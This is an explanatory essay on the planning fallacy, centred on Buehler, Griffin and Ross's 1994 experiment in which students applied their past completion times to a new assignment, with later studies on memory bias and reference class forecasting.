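# Relating past completion times to new plans: Buehler, Griffin and Ross's planning-fallacy experiment and its use in AI forecasting

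## Why people plan as if past delays did not count

The planning fallacy is a person's belief that their current project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department. Most citations give the date as 1979, when the report came out in a management-science series. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) then tested the idea on university students in five studies. In the fourth, the students' optimism disappeared only when they had to apply their past completion times to a new assignment. People now apply the idea to construction budgets and forecasts about AI.

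People commit the planning fallacy when they underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Someone who misjudges a job because they have never done one like it lacks that information. Students in one class survey told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished 68% of their past projects later than they expected, and about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Buehler later wrote that conscientious people often finish well before procrastinators, but that both groups typically underestimate how long they will take.

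People can believe that most of their past estimates were too short and that the new one is right without contradicting themselves, since some projects do finish on time. But a student who has run late two times in three needs a reason to think the new project is an exception, and people seem to trust the new estimate without looking for such a reason.

### The plan and the record

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes how novels of that sort usually sell. They argued that forecasters rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. In planning, this means thinking through the parts of the particular project, which they called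 an "internal approach". They recommended an "external approach", in which the planner treats the project as one of many and asks how long such projects usually take.

By 1993, when Kahneman and Lovallo published *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, the internal approach and its counterpart had the names that stuck, the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case at hand, usually a plan of how the work will go. The outside view is a prediction based on how similar past cases turned out.

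A careful plan tends to come out too short, and not just wrong, because small risks add up. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely. But with ten independent mishaps at a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is about 40%, and intuition handles that sum badly. Adding some slack helps less than one would hope, since planners start from their original figure and don't move far enough away from it. The outside view skips the sum. Nobody has to guess what will go wrong, because past completion times already include whatever went wrong. (Wishful thinking plays a part sometimes, Kahneman and Tversky allowed, but they noted that people often underestimate even when they pay a penalty for it.)

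Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, described running into the distinction himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Asked how this team compared with those, Fox rated it slightly below average.

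Fox had just written down an estimate in line with everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it to his own forecast until somebody asked. Even after hearing the numbers, the team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman did not count those eight years as a success for the outside view. He called the accuracy of the forecast a fluke, and Fox was working from memory. Fox's figures were also worse than "seven to ten years" suggests. If 40% of teams never finish, half of all teams have finished only when five in six of the successful ones have, which probably happens late in that range.

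### A correction in five steps

One could take all this as advice to throw away the plan and use the average. Kahneman and Tversky did not go that far. They thought that an expert's intuitive estimate usually contains useful information, and they wanted a forecast to keep as much of it as the expert's powers of prediction justify. In their procedure an analyst takes the expert through five steps:

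1. Choose a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare the new one. Someone must know its outcomes, or be able to assess them with reasonable confidence.
2. Estimate the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular to the new case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind track outcomes. The measure is the correlation between the two, r (the original has the Greek letter rho), which is 0 when the estimates carry no information and 1 when they track outcomes perfectly.
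5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, further when r is low:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's worked example, a publisher has a hunch that a new book will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher has no records from which to compute r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so the analyst asks how often the publisher would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, a rough estimate of r is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected sales estimate is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If r were 0, the hunch would have no effect and the estimate would be 4,000.

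Much of the difficulty is in step 1. A broad class gives a solid average but groups unlike things together. A narrow class, such as other books by the same author, is a natural comparison, but the new book may well sell more or fewer copies than any of them did. For a new kind of product, no class may seem to fit. In that case they suggested comparing the percentages by which projects overran their budgets. These are easier to compare across technologies than development costs, because what makes planning realistic or unrealistic is much the same everywhere. They acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure and offered it as a suggestion for better practice.

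### Bias and absolute error

Whether a correction works depends on which error it is meant to reduce. For example, four students might predict when they will finish an essay. Two predict dates that are 10 and 6 days too early, and two predict dates that are 6 and 10 days too late. If early dates count as negative, the errors are −10, −6, +6 and +10, which average zero. But the average error is 8 days if direction is ignored, and every prediction is wrong by at least 6 days.

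Optimistic bias is how much too early predictions are on average. Early and late errors cancel out in this average, so these four students show no bias. Absolute error is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, so they don't cancel out.

The two measures diverge in the first of the 1994 studies. An interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of their honours thesis and asked each for three completion dates: a best estimate, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. The averages in days cover only the 33 students who had finished when the records stopped two semesters later, and leaving out the other four can only make the predictions look more accurate.

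| Prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Signed gap | Absolute error | Finished by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | −21.6 | 22.6 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | −28.1 | 28.2 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | −6.9 | 23.2 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. Asking for the worst case cut the bias by two thirds but left the absolute error about the same. Based on the averages, predicted dates that were too early added about 22 days of error per student in the best estimates, and dates that were too late added half a day. In the worst-case predictions, the first figure fell to about 15 days and the second rose to about 8. Some students were now too pessimistic, and in the average their errors partly offset those of students who were still too optimistic.

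The students' best estimates still had a correlation of 0.77 with actual times, so those who expected to take longer generally did. But the 1977 formula would not have corrected them enough. With 55.5 days as the class average and 0.77 as r, it moves the average prediction only from 33.9 days to 38.9, which is still more than two weeks too early. Kahneman and Tversky built the formula for estimates that stray too far from the average in *either* direction, so it only partly corrects a whole group that leans the same way. Their change of unit looks more useful here. As a group, the thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. A supervisor who knew that overrun ratio (actual time divided by the time first predicted) could multiply next year's predictions by it, assuming the students are similar.

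### What the students had in mind

In their second study, Buehler and colleagues found that students also underestimated how long ordinary tasks would take. The students in the thesis study may have had no useful record to consult, because an honours thesis is a large and unfamiliar job and theirs had no outside deadline. This time, 104 students each named one school project and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they meant to finish within the week. They predicted 5.8 days for the school projects and reported taking 10.7. For the other tasks they predicted 5.0 days and reported taking 9.2. On average they put their chance of finishing the school project on time at 74%, but only 37% of them did. The researchers had warned some of the students that they would compare predictions with outcomes. Those students were just as optimistic, so the others were probably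 not just trying to look good.

Deadlines explained the students' behaviour much better than their predictions did. The 62 students whose school project had an outside deadline had an average of 12.9 days to finish it, predicted they would need 5.9 and took 11.0. The deadlines correlated strongly with the students' finishing times (0.82) but only weakly with their predictions (0.23).

In the third study, the researchers examined how people reason when they predict completion times. Seventy-eight students talked into a tape recorder while they worked out when they would finish a school project, and assistants sorted what they said into categories. Plans for the task made up 71% of the thoughts, past experience 7%, and possible problems 3%. Nearly all the past experience was about projects that had gone well; past problems accounted for about 1% of the thoughts. Students who finished the project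 had predicted 6.0 days and took 7.1.

This is what we would expect if people take the inside view, but I wouldn't treat it as a complete record of what influenced their predictions.

 the deadline took up only 15% of the thoughts, yet the predictions followed the deadlines closely (0.87), so something can shape a prediction while the student hardly mentions it. Past delays might have done the same. Students who met their predicted date were also no more likely to have mentioned the past than students who missed it, although with so few mentions the study could hardly have detected a difference.

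The same students then recalled one occasion when they had missed their own predicted date and one when a friend had, and explained both. Four assistants rated the explanations on seven-point scales. They rated the causes students gave for their own delays as more temporary than those given for friends' delays (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the one project (4.2 against 3.6). Students also blamed outside circumstances somewhat more for their own delays, but that difference was not statistically significant. Buehler and colleagues noted as a weakness that the students chose which episodes to explain and may have picked delays that really were unusual.

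### Three obstacles

Buehler and colleagues proposed three obstacles to explain how people can remember past delays and still plan optimistically. The simplest is that people think about the future when they make predictions. Someone who wants to know when a job will be done imagines how the coming days will go, which doesn't require thinking about past jobs.

People who do look back have to decide which past projects count as similar, a difficulty Kahneman and Tversky also faced when choosing a reference class. A lab report, a group presentation and a long essay may seem too different to average. Outsiders can have the same problem. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a play-money betting site, in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The outcomes came true 4.4 percentage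 points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. One explanation they consider is that a stranger sees the goal but knows little about the person's habits and has no obvious class of cases to compare it with.

The last obstacle is that people explain away past delays. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who never finishes the work she takes home for the weekend and blames the latest failure on a visit from her in-laws. This weekend the in-laws are away, so she packs a full briefcase again. Her explanation may be true, but something comes up most weekends, and she can't see that by examining the weekends one at a time. She could list all her past failures and still pack the same briefcase. So a reminder of them may not change her plans much unless she also has to work out what they imply for this weekend. The fourth study tested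 this possibility.

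## The 1994 experiment: recalling the past and applying it

In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 psychology students the same small assignment and asked each when they would finish it. The students thought they were helping to test a new computer tutorial. They had to work through three sections of it, which took about an hour, and return for a second session one or two weeks later. Anyone who hadn't finished by then would not get course credit. They could do the work on any day but the first. The computer secretly recorded when each student finished, so the results did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

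Every student also described their record with similar assignments, meaning short ones with a fixed deadline. They estimated what share they had finished four or more days early, three days early, and so on through to four or more days late, and then gave their typical finishing time. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in what they did just before predicting:

- The control group made its predictions first and described past assignments afterwards.
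- Students in the recall condition described their past assignments first. The prediction question then asked them to keep those experiences in mind.
- Students in the recall-relevant condition also described their past assignments first, and then had to apply them to the new one by answering two more questions.

These two questions link the student's past experience to the new tutorial. The first asked for the date and time the student would finish if they finished as far ahead of the deadline as usual. If the deadline was noon on Friday, a student who usually finished a day early would write "Thursday, noon". The second asked for a plausible scenario, based on past experience, in which they finished at that time. The same student might describe putting the tutorial off until an essay was done and then finding the computer room full. After answering both questions, the student predicted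 when they would actually finish, and this prediction did not have to match either answer.

| | Control | Recall | Recall-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Bias (days) | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling the past made almost no difference to students' predictions. Students in the recall condition wrote that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and were then asked to bear this in mind when making their prediction. They still predicted that they would finish roughly five days before this one. The linking step shifted predictions by about a day and a half, but it had no detectable effect on when students did the work, as the differences in actual times were small enough to be chance.

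The students' explanations at the second session suggest one reason why recall had so little effect. Students who finished later than predicted rated their reasons as more temporary than punctual students rated theirs (4.5 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to this type of assignment (4.2 against 3.1). Everyone explained the same assignment, whereas students in the third study had chosen which delays to explain. But this still compares different people, and Buehler and colleagues point out that those who finish on time may simply lead more stable lives.

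### How strong the evidence is

The statistical evidence is modest. Students in the recall-relevant condition predicted later finishes than those in the recall condition, with a p-value just under the usual threshold of .05. If the linking step did nothing, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in twenty. For the comparison with the control group, p was just under .04. The clearest result is that 24 of 40 students in the recall-relevant condition finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 28 of 83 in the other two groups combined (p < .01).

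Buehler and colleagues tested whether each group's bias differed from zero, and found that it did in the control and recall groups but not in the recall-relevant group. They did not report whether the biases differed from *each other*, which is the more direct question. Their figures allow a rough answer. If errors varied about as much in the recall-relevant group as in the others, the 0.9-day gap in bias between recall and recall-relevant is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in six. (Part of the trouble is that the recall group happened to finish 0.7 days sooner, which made its predictions look better.)

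Results this close to the significance threshold often fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, including the one that published the 1994 experiment. Nearly all the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and studies with weaker original evidence tended to replicate less often. Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated about 49% of the psychology papers they retested, and the median effect in psychology fell from a correlation of 0.29 to 0.11. Both projects drew on papers from 2008 or later, so their results may not apply closely to a study from 1994. Still, the linking step's true effect on predictions is probably smaller than a day and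 a half.

### Less biased but no more accurate

The linking step nearly removed the bias but left the absolute error about the same. In the control group, predictions that were too early added a little over 1.5 days of error per student, and predictions that were too late added about a quarter of a day. In the recall-relevant group, the two figures were about 1.0 and 0.9 days. The linking step therefore reduced the error from optimism by roughly half a day per student and increased the error from pessimism by slightly more.

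When people's predictions are too early on average, adding time to all of them can make them more or less accurate, depending on how the errors are spread. If four students finish exactly when they predicted and a fifth finishes 6.5 days late, the bias is −1.3 days and the average absolute error is 1.3 days. If all five had added 1.3 days to their predictions, the bias would disappear, but the average absolute error would rise to about 2.1 days, because four exact predictions would now be off by 1.3 days and the fifth would still be off by 5.2. Errors in the thesis study had roughly this shape, with many predictions close to the mark and a long tail of students who finished far later than they expected.

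To reduce the typical error, the extra days have to be added to the predictions of the students who will need them. There is no good evidence that the linking step helped with this. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.60 in the control group, 0.62 in the recall group and 0.75 in the recall-relevant group, but Buehler and colleagues did not count the last figure as an improvement. With about 40 students per group, a difference of that size can easily be due to chance.

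Less biased predictions can still be useful. A colleague waiting for the work mostly cares whether it will be ready on the promised day, and by that standard 60% is much better than 29%. Buehler and colleagues make this point and add that people tend to remember dramatic failures, which less optimistic forecasts make rarer. But they also note that some forecasters are harmed by errors in both directions. A professional whose predictions are far too pessimistic as often as they are far too optimistic will soon lose their clients.

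### What the students' records were worth

The linking step was supposed to tie each prediction to the student's own history, but it apparently failed. Students who usually finished closer to their deadlines did not predict significantly later finishes than the rest in any group, including the one that had just worked out what their habits implied. When the students listed their thoughts while predicting, only one in eight in the recall-relevant condition mentioned the past. That figure may be too low, since these students had just written about the past and might not have wanted to repeat themselves.

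Buehler and colleagues suggest that these students rejected the particular date, but that the exercise may still have led them to accept that something unforeseen would probably delay them, so they shifted their predictions later. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and none of the listed thoughts directly supports it.

The students lost little by ignoring their past completion times. The typical times they reported had a correlation of only 0.19 with their actual finishing times, so they were nearly useless for telling who would finish early and who would finish late. The students said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies day 5.7 with a one-week deadline and day 12.7 with a two-week one. On average, they finished on day 4.3 and day 9.1, so predictions based on these reports would have been 1.4 and 3.6 days too late. Measured against the same averages,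 the control group's predictions were 0.7 and 1.7 days too early, which is about half as large an error.

Buehler and colleagues do not know why the students finished so much sooner than they said they usually did. The students may have misremembered when they usually finished, or the tutorial may not have been much like the assignments they had in mind. "Days before the deadline" may also have been a poor measure. Students with one week finished 2.7 days early and students with two weeks finished 4.9 days early, but both groups used a similar share of their time, 61% and 65%. Past completion times expressed as a share of the time available might have been easier to apply to a new deadline.

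Combining the past with the plan, as in Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula, does better than either alone. If the class averages are the 5.7 and 12.7 days implied by past habit, and r is 0.6 as in the control group, the corrected predictions are:

5.7 + 0.6 × (3.6 − 5.7) ≈ 4.4 days

12.7 + 0.6 × (7.4 − 12.7) ≈ 9.5 days

| Deadline | Control group's prediction | Implied by past habit | Corrected prediction | Actual average, all groups |
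|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Two weeks | 7.4 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

This calculation illustrates the formula after the fact but does not test it. No student made this calculation, and nobody could have known r before the results came in. The close fit is also partly luck, because the plans were too early and the remembered times were too late, so a mixture of the two is close to the actual times. With the correct class averages, 4.3 and 9.1 days, the formula would have given 3.9 and 8.1 days, which is still too early. Because these are all group averages, they can't show whether the formula would have reduced individual students' errors.

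### Was it the past that changed the predictions?

Buehler and colleagues raise the possibility that the linking step just prompted students to add a crude safety margin. This fits the results well, because predictions moved later but not in line with each student's own habits. Kahneman and Tversky had warned that people who add slack usually add too little. The average margin happened to be about right in this experiment, but it might not be for a different task.

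The students may also have guessed that the researchers wanted later predictions. Buehler and colleagues answer that students who were merely going along would have copied the date they had just worked out, so their predictions would have matched their typical times, about one day before the deadline. The average prediction was actually about four days before it. This is a good argument against mindless copying, but a weaker one against a subtler kind of compliance, where a student gathers that "later" is the right answer and adds a day or two.

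A more serious problem is that the linking step had students both draw on their past experience and, in its second question, imagine the work going slowly. Imagining slow progress might have been enough to make their predictions less optimistic, since earlier research had found that people can become less overconfident when they imagine alternatives to what they expect. The experiment had no fourth group that wrote a pessimistic scenario without consulting its past. Such a group would have helped to separate the two explanations. Buehler and colleagues note that each scenario's end date came from the student's own record and that its obstacles were supposed to come from past problems, but they accept that they cannot say which part of the procedure produced the effect.

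Six years later, Buehler, Griffin, Ross and colleagues tested pessimistic scenarios alone in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark et al., 2000). In their first experiment, students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for an assignment due within three weeks, and then predicted when they would really finish. In the worst-case scenarios, they finished an average of 0.7 days after the deadline. But the same students predicted they would really finish 1.4 days before it, about the same as the 1.1 days predicted by students who had written realistic scenarios.

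Other versions did no better. When students wrote three scenarios in a row, their final predictions followed the first and most hopeful one. In a third experiment, students who wrote both a best case and a worst case, in either order, made much the same predictions as students who wrote neither.

Students rated their worst cases as less plausible than their best cases, so they might have had good reason to dismiss the worst cases. To check this, Newby-Clark and colleagues had 98 students write about finishing their income tax returns, and told some to make a pessimistic scenario plausible and others to make it implausible. The first group predicted that they would file 14.0 days before the deadline and the second group 15.8 days, which was not a significant difference.

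This makes it less likely that the scenario alone produced the 1994 result, but I think the question remains open.

In the first experiment, students expected to finish only a day or so before the deadline and none predicted missing it, so their predictions could not have moved much later. The students with tax returns could have predicted much later dates, but that experiment had no group without a scenario. Neither paper tested the linking step's first question, about the date implied by past habit, without the second.

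### Predicting for someone else

Newby-Clark and colleagues suspect that people dismiss pessimistic scenarios because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome any problems that come up. An outsider has less reason to do that. In their last experiment, 98 observers each read one of the tax scenarios and predicted when its writer would actually file. Although the observers knew that the researchers had dictated the tone, those who read a pessimistic scenario predicted 6.4 days before the deadline, and those who read an optimistic one predicted 21.6. Both groups were wrong by more than a week, predicting too late a date after pessimistic scenarios and too early a date after optimistic ones.

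The fifth of the 1994 studies compared people's own predictions with those of observers. Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 new students and assigned three of them to each of the 41 students in the control group. Each observer saw the student's deadline, instructions and own prediction, along with a few personal details. One of the three also saw the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, another saw the student's past finishing times, and the third saw both.

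On average, the students predicted they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, an underestimate of 1.3 days. The observers predicted that the students would take 8.5 days, an overestimate of 1.7 days. The average absolute error was 2.7 days for the observers and 1.8 for the students, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In their listed thoughts, 48% of all observers mentioned the past, compared with 2.4% of the students they were judging. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the control students described their past only after they had predicted. But even in the two groups of students who described their past before predicting, only about 12% mentioned it, compared with about 70% of the observers who saw a student's past times. Those observers' predictions also correlated somewhat with the past times (0.29 and 0.27).

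Even so, past completion times explain only part of the gap. Observers who saw a student's thoughts but not the past times predicted 8.0 days, close to the 8.8 days predicted by those who saw only the past times. Of the observers who saw only the student's thoughts, 59% also mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the students. Buehler and colleagues attributed this to their different tasks, since the students were planning how to get the tutorial done while the observers were judging whether to believe them.

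As in the worked example, the students finished this assignment much sooner than their records implied, so observers who relied on the past times predicted too late a finish. Buehler and colleagues therefore do not expect observers to be too pessimistic in general. When a task takes longer than a person's earlier ones did, they expect observers to predict too early a finish as well.

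## Later tests and rival explanations, 2003 to 2020

In a 2003 study by Buehler and Griffin, recalling the past again failed to change predictions. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, cites the study alongside the 1994 recall condition. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite the same study as evidence that making a detailed, concrete plan can make people even more optimistic.

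Reminding people of their past completion times should have little effect if they set those times aside when they plan. The same is true if they already use those times but misremember them, because they would only recall the same wrong figure.

### Ignoring the past or misremembering it

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in 2005 for a memory-bias account, in which people do base predictions on how long similar tasks took but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. Thomas and König (2018) explain in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* that people rarely keep track of how long everyday tasks take, so they remember only an impression. People who ignore past tasks need prompting to consider them, but people who misremember how long those tasks took will repeat their mistake unless they have a record.

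Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, looked at tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate the duration of long ones, both when remembering and when predicting. The memory-bias account predicts this match, but anything that distorts people's sense of time in general would also produce it.

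Better evidence comes from experiments in which people learned how long a task had actually taken. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) had students predict how long a task would take after telling them how long they had spent on a similar one. The tasks were counting paper and writing an essay. In a third experiment, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long the task took others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments.

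People can also mispredict by relying too readily on the past. Thomas, Newstead and Handley (2004), in *The Impact of Prior Task Experience on Bias in Predictions of Duration*, had students build a toy castle. Those who had just built a single wall, which took about half a minute, predicted 435 seconds for the whole castle and took 556. Those who had just built half the castle predicted 551 seconds and took 498. In a second experiment, students who first did a short puzzle unrelated to castles underestimated the castle's building time about as much as those who had built the wall. The length of the previous task seems to have acted as an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little, and this can happen even when they remember that length perfectly.

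Predictions can also improve without a record of past completion times. In *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration*, König, Wirz and colleagues (2015) had 63 students colour in a dinosaur and assemble a Lego bird, in either order. After the first task, half of the students estimated how long it had taken. They weren't told the actual time, but they underestimated the second task less than the other students did.

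Thomas and König ran three experiments on the effects of task experience and feedback about past completion times. Students did two tasks, a week apart. The second was always formatting an essay, and the first was either formatting the same essay or building a toy castle. In the first experiment, all 40 students were told exactly how long their first task had taken. The second experiment varied whether students had to recall that time before predicting how long the second task would take, and the third varied whether they were told it at all. In every experiment, students who had done the same task before made less biased predictions, but the feedback made no difference.

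Practice may explain some of that benefit. In the first experiment, students new to the essay took 20 to 25% longer than students who had formatted it before. The practised students had underestimated their time on the first attempt, so even an unchanged prediction would have been closer the second time because they worked faster. The disagreement with Roy and colleagues over feedback is harder to explain. Students could have forgotten a number within a week, but prompting them to recall it did not help either.

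Nearly all of this evidence is about minutes of work in one sitting, whereas the students in 1994 predicted the day they would finish. Wiese and colleagues call these performance time and completion time. Completion time also depends on interruptions, competing demands and procrastination, and people are more optimistic about it. Friesdorf thinks this distinction may be why researchers disagree about memory. Someone can have a poor idea of how many hours an essay took and still remember handing it in the night before it was due. Even a perfect log of working hours would not be enough to predict when that person will finish the next essay.

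### Reference class forecasting

Someone who has good figures for past projects still has to turn them into a forecast. Reference class forecasting is a set procedure for doing this, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's proposal. Friesdorf gives three steps, following the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects.
2. Use credible records to work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
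3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For instance, a town planning a tram line might multiply the time in its first schedule by the typical overrun ratio of comparable lines. Flyvbjerg and colleagues first used the procedure in 2004 to estimate the cost of transport projects, and in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended using it alongside traditional methods.

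Friesdorf cites tests in which the procedure reduced overruns on large construction projects, as do Wiese and colleagues. These tests are evidence about bias rather than accuracy, since a bigger budget reduces overruns even if it is no closer to each project's actual cost. Wiese and colleagues add that planners can rarely identify a class of comparable projects as easily as they can for these.

### Reminders that work for other people

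Friesdorf, whose doctorate Buehler supervised, tried reference class forecasting on people's own assignments and work projects. Two preliminary studies tested whether reminding people of their past lateness would be enough.

In Study 1, 186 students estimated that they finished 36% of their projects later than predicted, 39% on time and 25% early. Half of the students made these estimates before predicting when they would finish a new project, and half made them afterwards. Among students whose projects had deadlines, those who made the estimates first predicted they would need 12.1 days and the others predicted 11.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

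The students may not have thought they were late often enough to correct for it. So in Study 2, Friesdorf had some of the 169 students read a made-up magazine article that described real research on the planning fallacy. Everyone then imagined a 12-page report due in 14 days and predicted when either they or a typical student at their university would finish it. Students who had read the article predicted that the typical student would take 11.9 days, compared with 10.0 among those who hadn't. Both groups predicted 10.5 days for themselves. Nearly all the readers found the article believable, but they apparently didn't apply it to themselves.

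### Listing past projects and using their average

Studies 3 to 6 had 1,392 people in their final samples, all of whom predicted when they would finish a real project of their own. None of them answered the two questions of the 1994 linking step, so these studies test the same idea without repeating the experiment. Study 3 used 222 students, and Study 4 used 285 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. Both studies had four groups:

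- The control group simply predicted.
- The list-only group first named five or six similar projects and gave the number of days before or after the deadline that they had finished each one.
- The deadline-average group did the same and then saw its average. The instructions told people to base their prediction on it unless they had better information.
- The prediction-average group made a first prediction, listed how many days before or after their *own predictions* they had finished past projects, saw that average with similar advice, and predicted again.

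In the table, predictions are in days before the deadline, and a negative bias means that people finished later than they predicted. The bias figures cover only the 114 people in Study 3 and 152 in Study 4 who later gave a usable finishing date.

| Group | Study 3 prediction | Study 3 bias | Study 4 prediction | Study 4 bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.05 | −1.21 | 1.82 | −1.28 |
| List only | 1.96 | −1.23 | 1.14 | −0.12 |
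| Deadline average | 1.70 | −0.55 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| Prediction average | 1.17 | −0.44 | 1.04 | +0.47 |

In Study 3, listing past projects had no effect by itself, as in 1994. Only the prediction-average group predicted significantly later finishes than the control group. Its bias was also smaller, but with so few finishing dates, that difference could be due to chance.

The students' memories suggest why comparing past finishes with deadlines helped so little. They remembered finishing about 1.7 days before their deadlines, which was close to what the control group predicted, so the average gave them hardly any reason to change their predictions. The students in the follow-up actually finished 1.1 days before the deadline. Comparing past finishes with past predictions gives more reason to change, since people in the prediction-average group remembered finishing 0.65 days later than they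 had predicted. Friesdorf argues that this difference bears directly on whether one's predictions can be trusted, whereas somebody else usually sets the deadline. The measure is similar to an overrun ratio but is counted in days, so it may not carry over from a short project to a long one. It is also harder to remember, because people tend to know when something was due but may have revised their own prediction several times.

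Study 4 makes this explanation less convincing. Listing past projects now changed predictions by itself, while the deadline-average group did not differ significantly from the control group. People in the prediction-average group remembered finishing past projects 0.77 days earlier than predicted. If they had followed the advice, they would have kept their first prediction or moved it earlier, but they moved it almost half a day later. Friesdorf suggests that they may have misread the average, stopped trusting their own memories, or taken a hint from the instructions, whose only example was of someone who finishes late.

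That group also finished its projects about a day sooner than the control group, which accounts for more than half of the difference in bias. Friesdorf had not expected this result and would want it replicated before believing it.

### From too early to too late

Study 5 was supposed to show which parts of the procedure mattered. Friesdorf assigned 401 students to six groups, but a programming error in the survey lost the predictions of both groups that had seen their average, including the only group to go through the full procedure. Of the two remaining groups that listed past projects, one predicted significantly later finishes than the control group and the other did not.

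The study had a second control group, which predicted twice with nothing in between. Its second predictions were 0.3 days later than its first, and neither of the two listing groups differed significantly from this control group. Asking people again may be enough to make them a little more cautious.

Friesdorf ran the design again in Study 6, this time with 484 American adults and no lost data. All four groups that listed past projects predicted significantly later finishes than people who predicted once, averaging 0.6 days before the deadline compared with 1.8. Neither seeing the average nor making a first prediction made a detectable difference.

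For the 273 people with usable finishing dates, predictions were on average 0.44 days too early in the two control groups combined and 0.42 days too late in the four listing groups. The procedure reversed the direction of the average error but left its size about the same. More people in the listing groups finished by the date they had predicted (72% against 61%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

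Friesdorf judged the procedure mainly by its effect on bias. The published averages and standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the errors spread) also allow a rough check of accuracy. Root-mean-square error is like absolute error but gives more weight to large misses:

typical miss = √(bias² + SD²)

Control groups: √(0.44² + 2.28²) ≈ 2.3 days

Listing groups: √(0.42² + 2.23²) ≈ 2.3 days

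In Study 6, as in 1994, predictions became less optimistic but no more accurate. The typical miss was 2.6 days for people who went through the full procedure and 2.5 days for people who predicted once. Accuracy appeared to improve in Study 4, where the typical miss was 2.6 days in the control group and 1.8 days in the prediction-average group. But only 39 people in the prediction-average group gave finishing dates, and the gain did not reappear in Study 6.

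### A blunt adjustment

If people were applying their own records, those who remembered being latest should have made the latest predictions. In Study 6, the strength of this pattern depended on whether people had made a first prediction. Remembered lateness correlated with later predictions at 0.57 and 0.49 in the two listing groups that had made one, compared with 0.19 and 0.08 in the two that hadn't. Yet the group with the 0.08 correlation made the latest predictions. Friesdorf suggests that the exercise may work through a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment process", in which people accept that they should add some time and do so without much regard to how late they usually are. Buehler and colleagues had suspected something similar of the recall-relevant condition.

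A blunt adjustment is not always worse than a careful one, because a person's record may be a poor guide. In Study 6, remembered lateness had no reliable relation to actual finishing times. Predictions correlated at only 0.09 with actual times in the group that went through the full procedure, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 in the other groups. With 46 people, that could be chance, but it would also be expected if people tied their predictions more closely to memories that carried little information. In four of the six groups in Study 5, however, remembered lateness correlated at 0.48 to 0.59 with how late students actually finished, a much stronger link than in the 1994 experiment. Those students could have benefited from using their own records.

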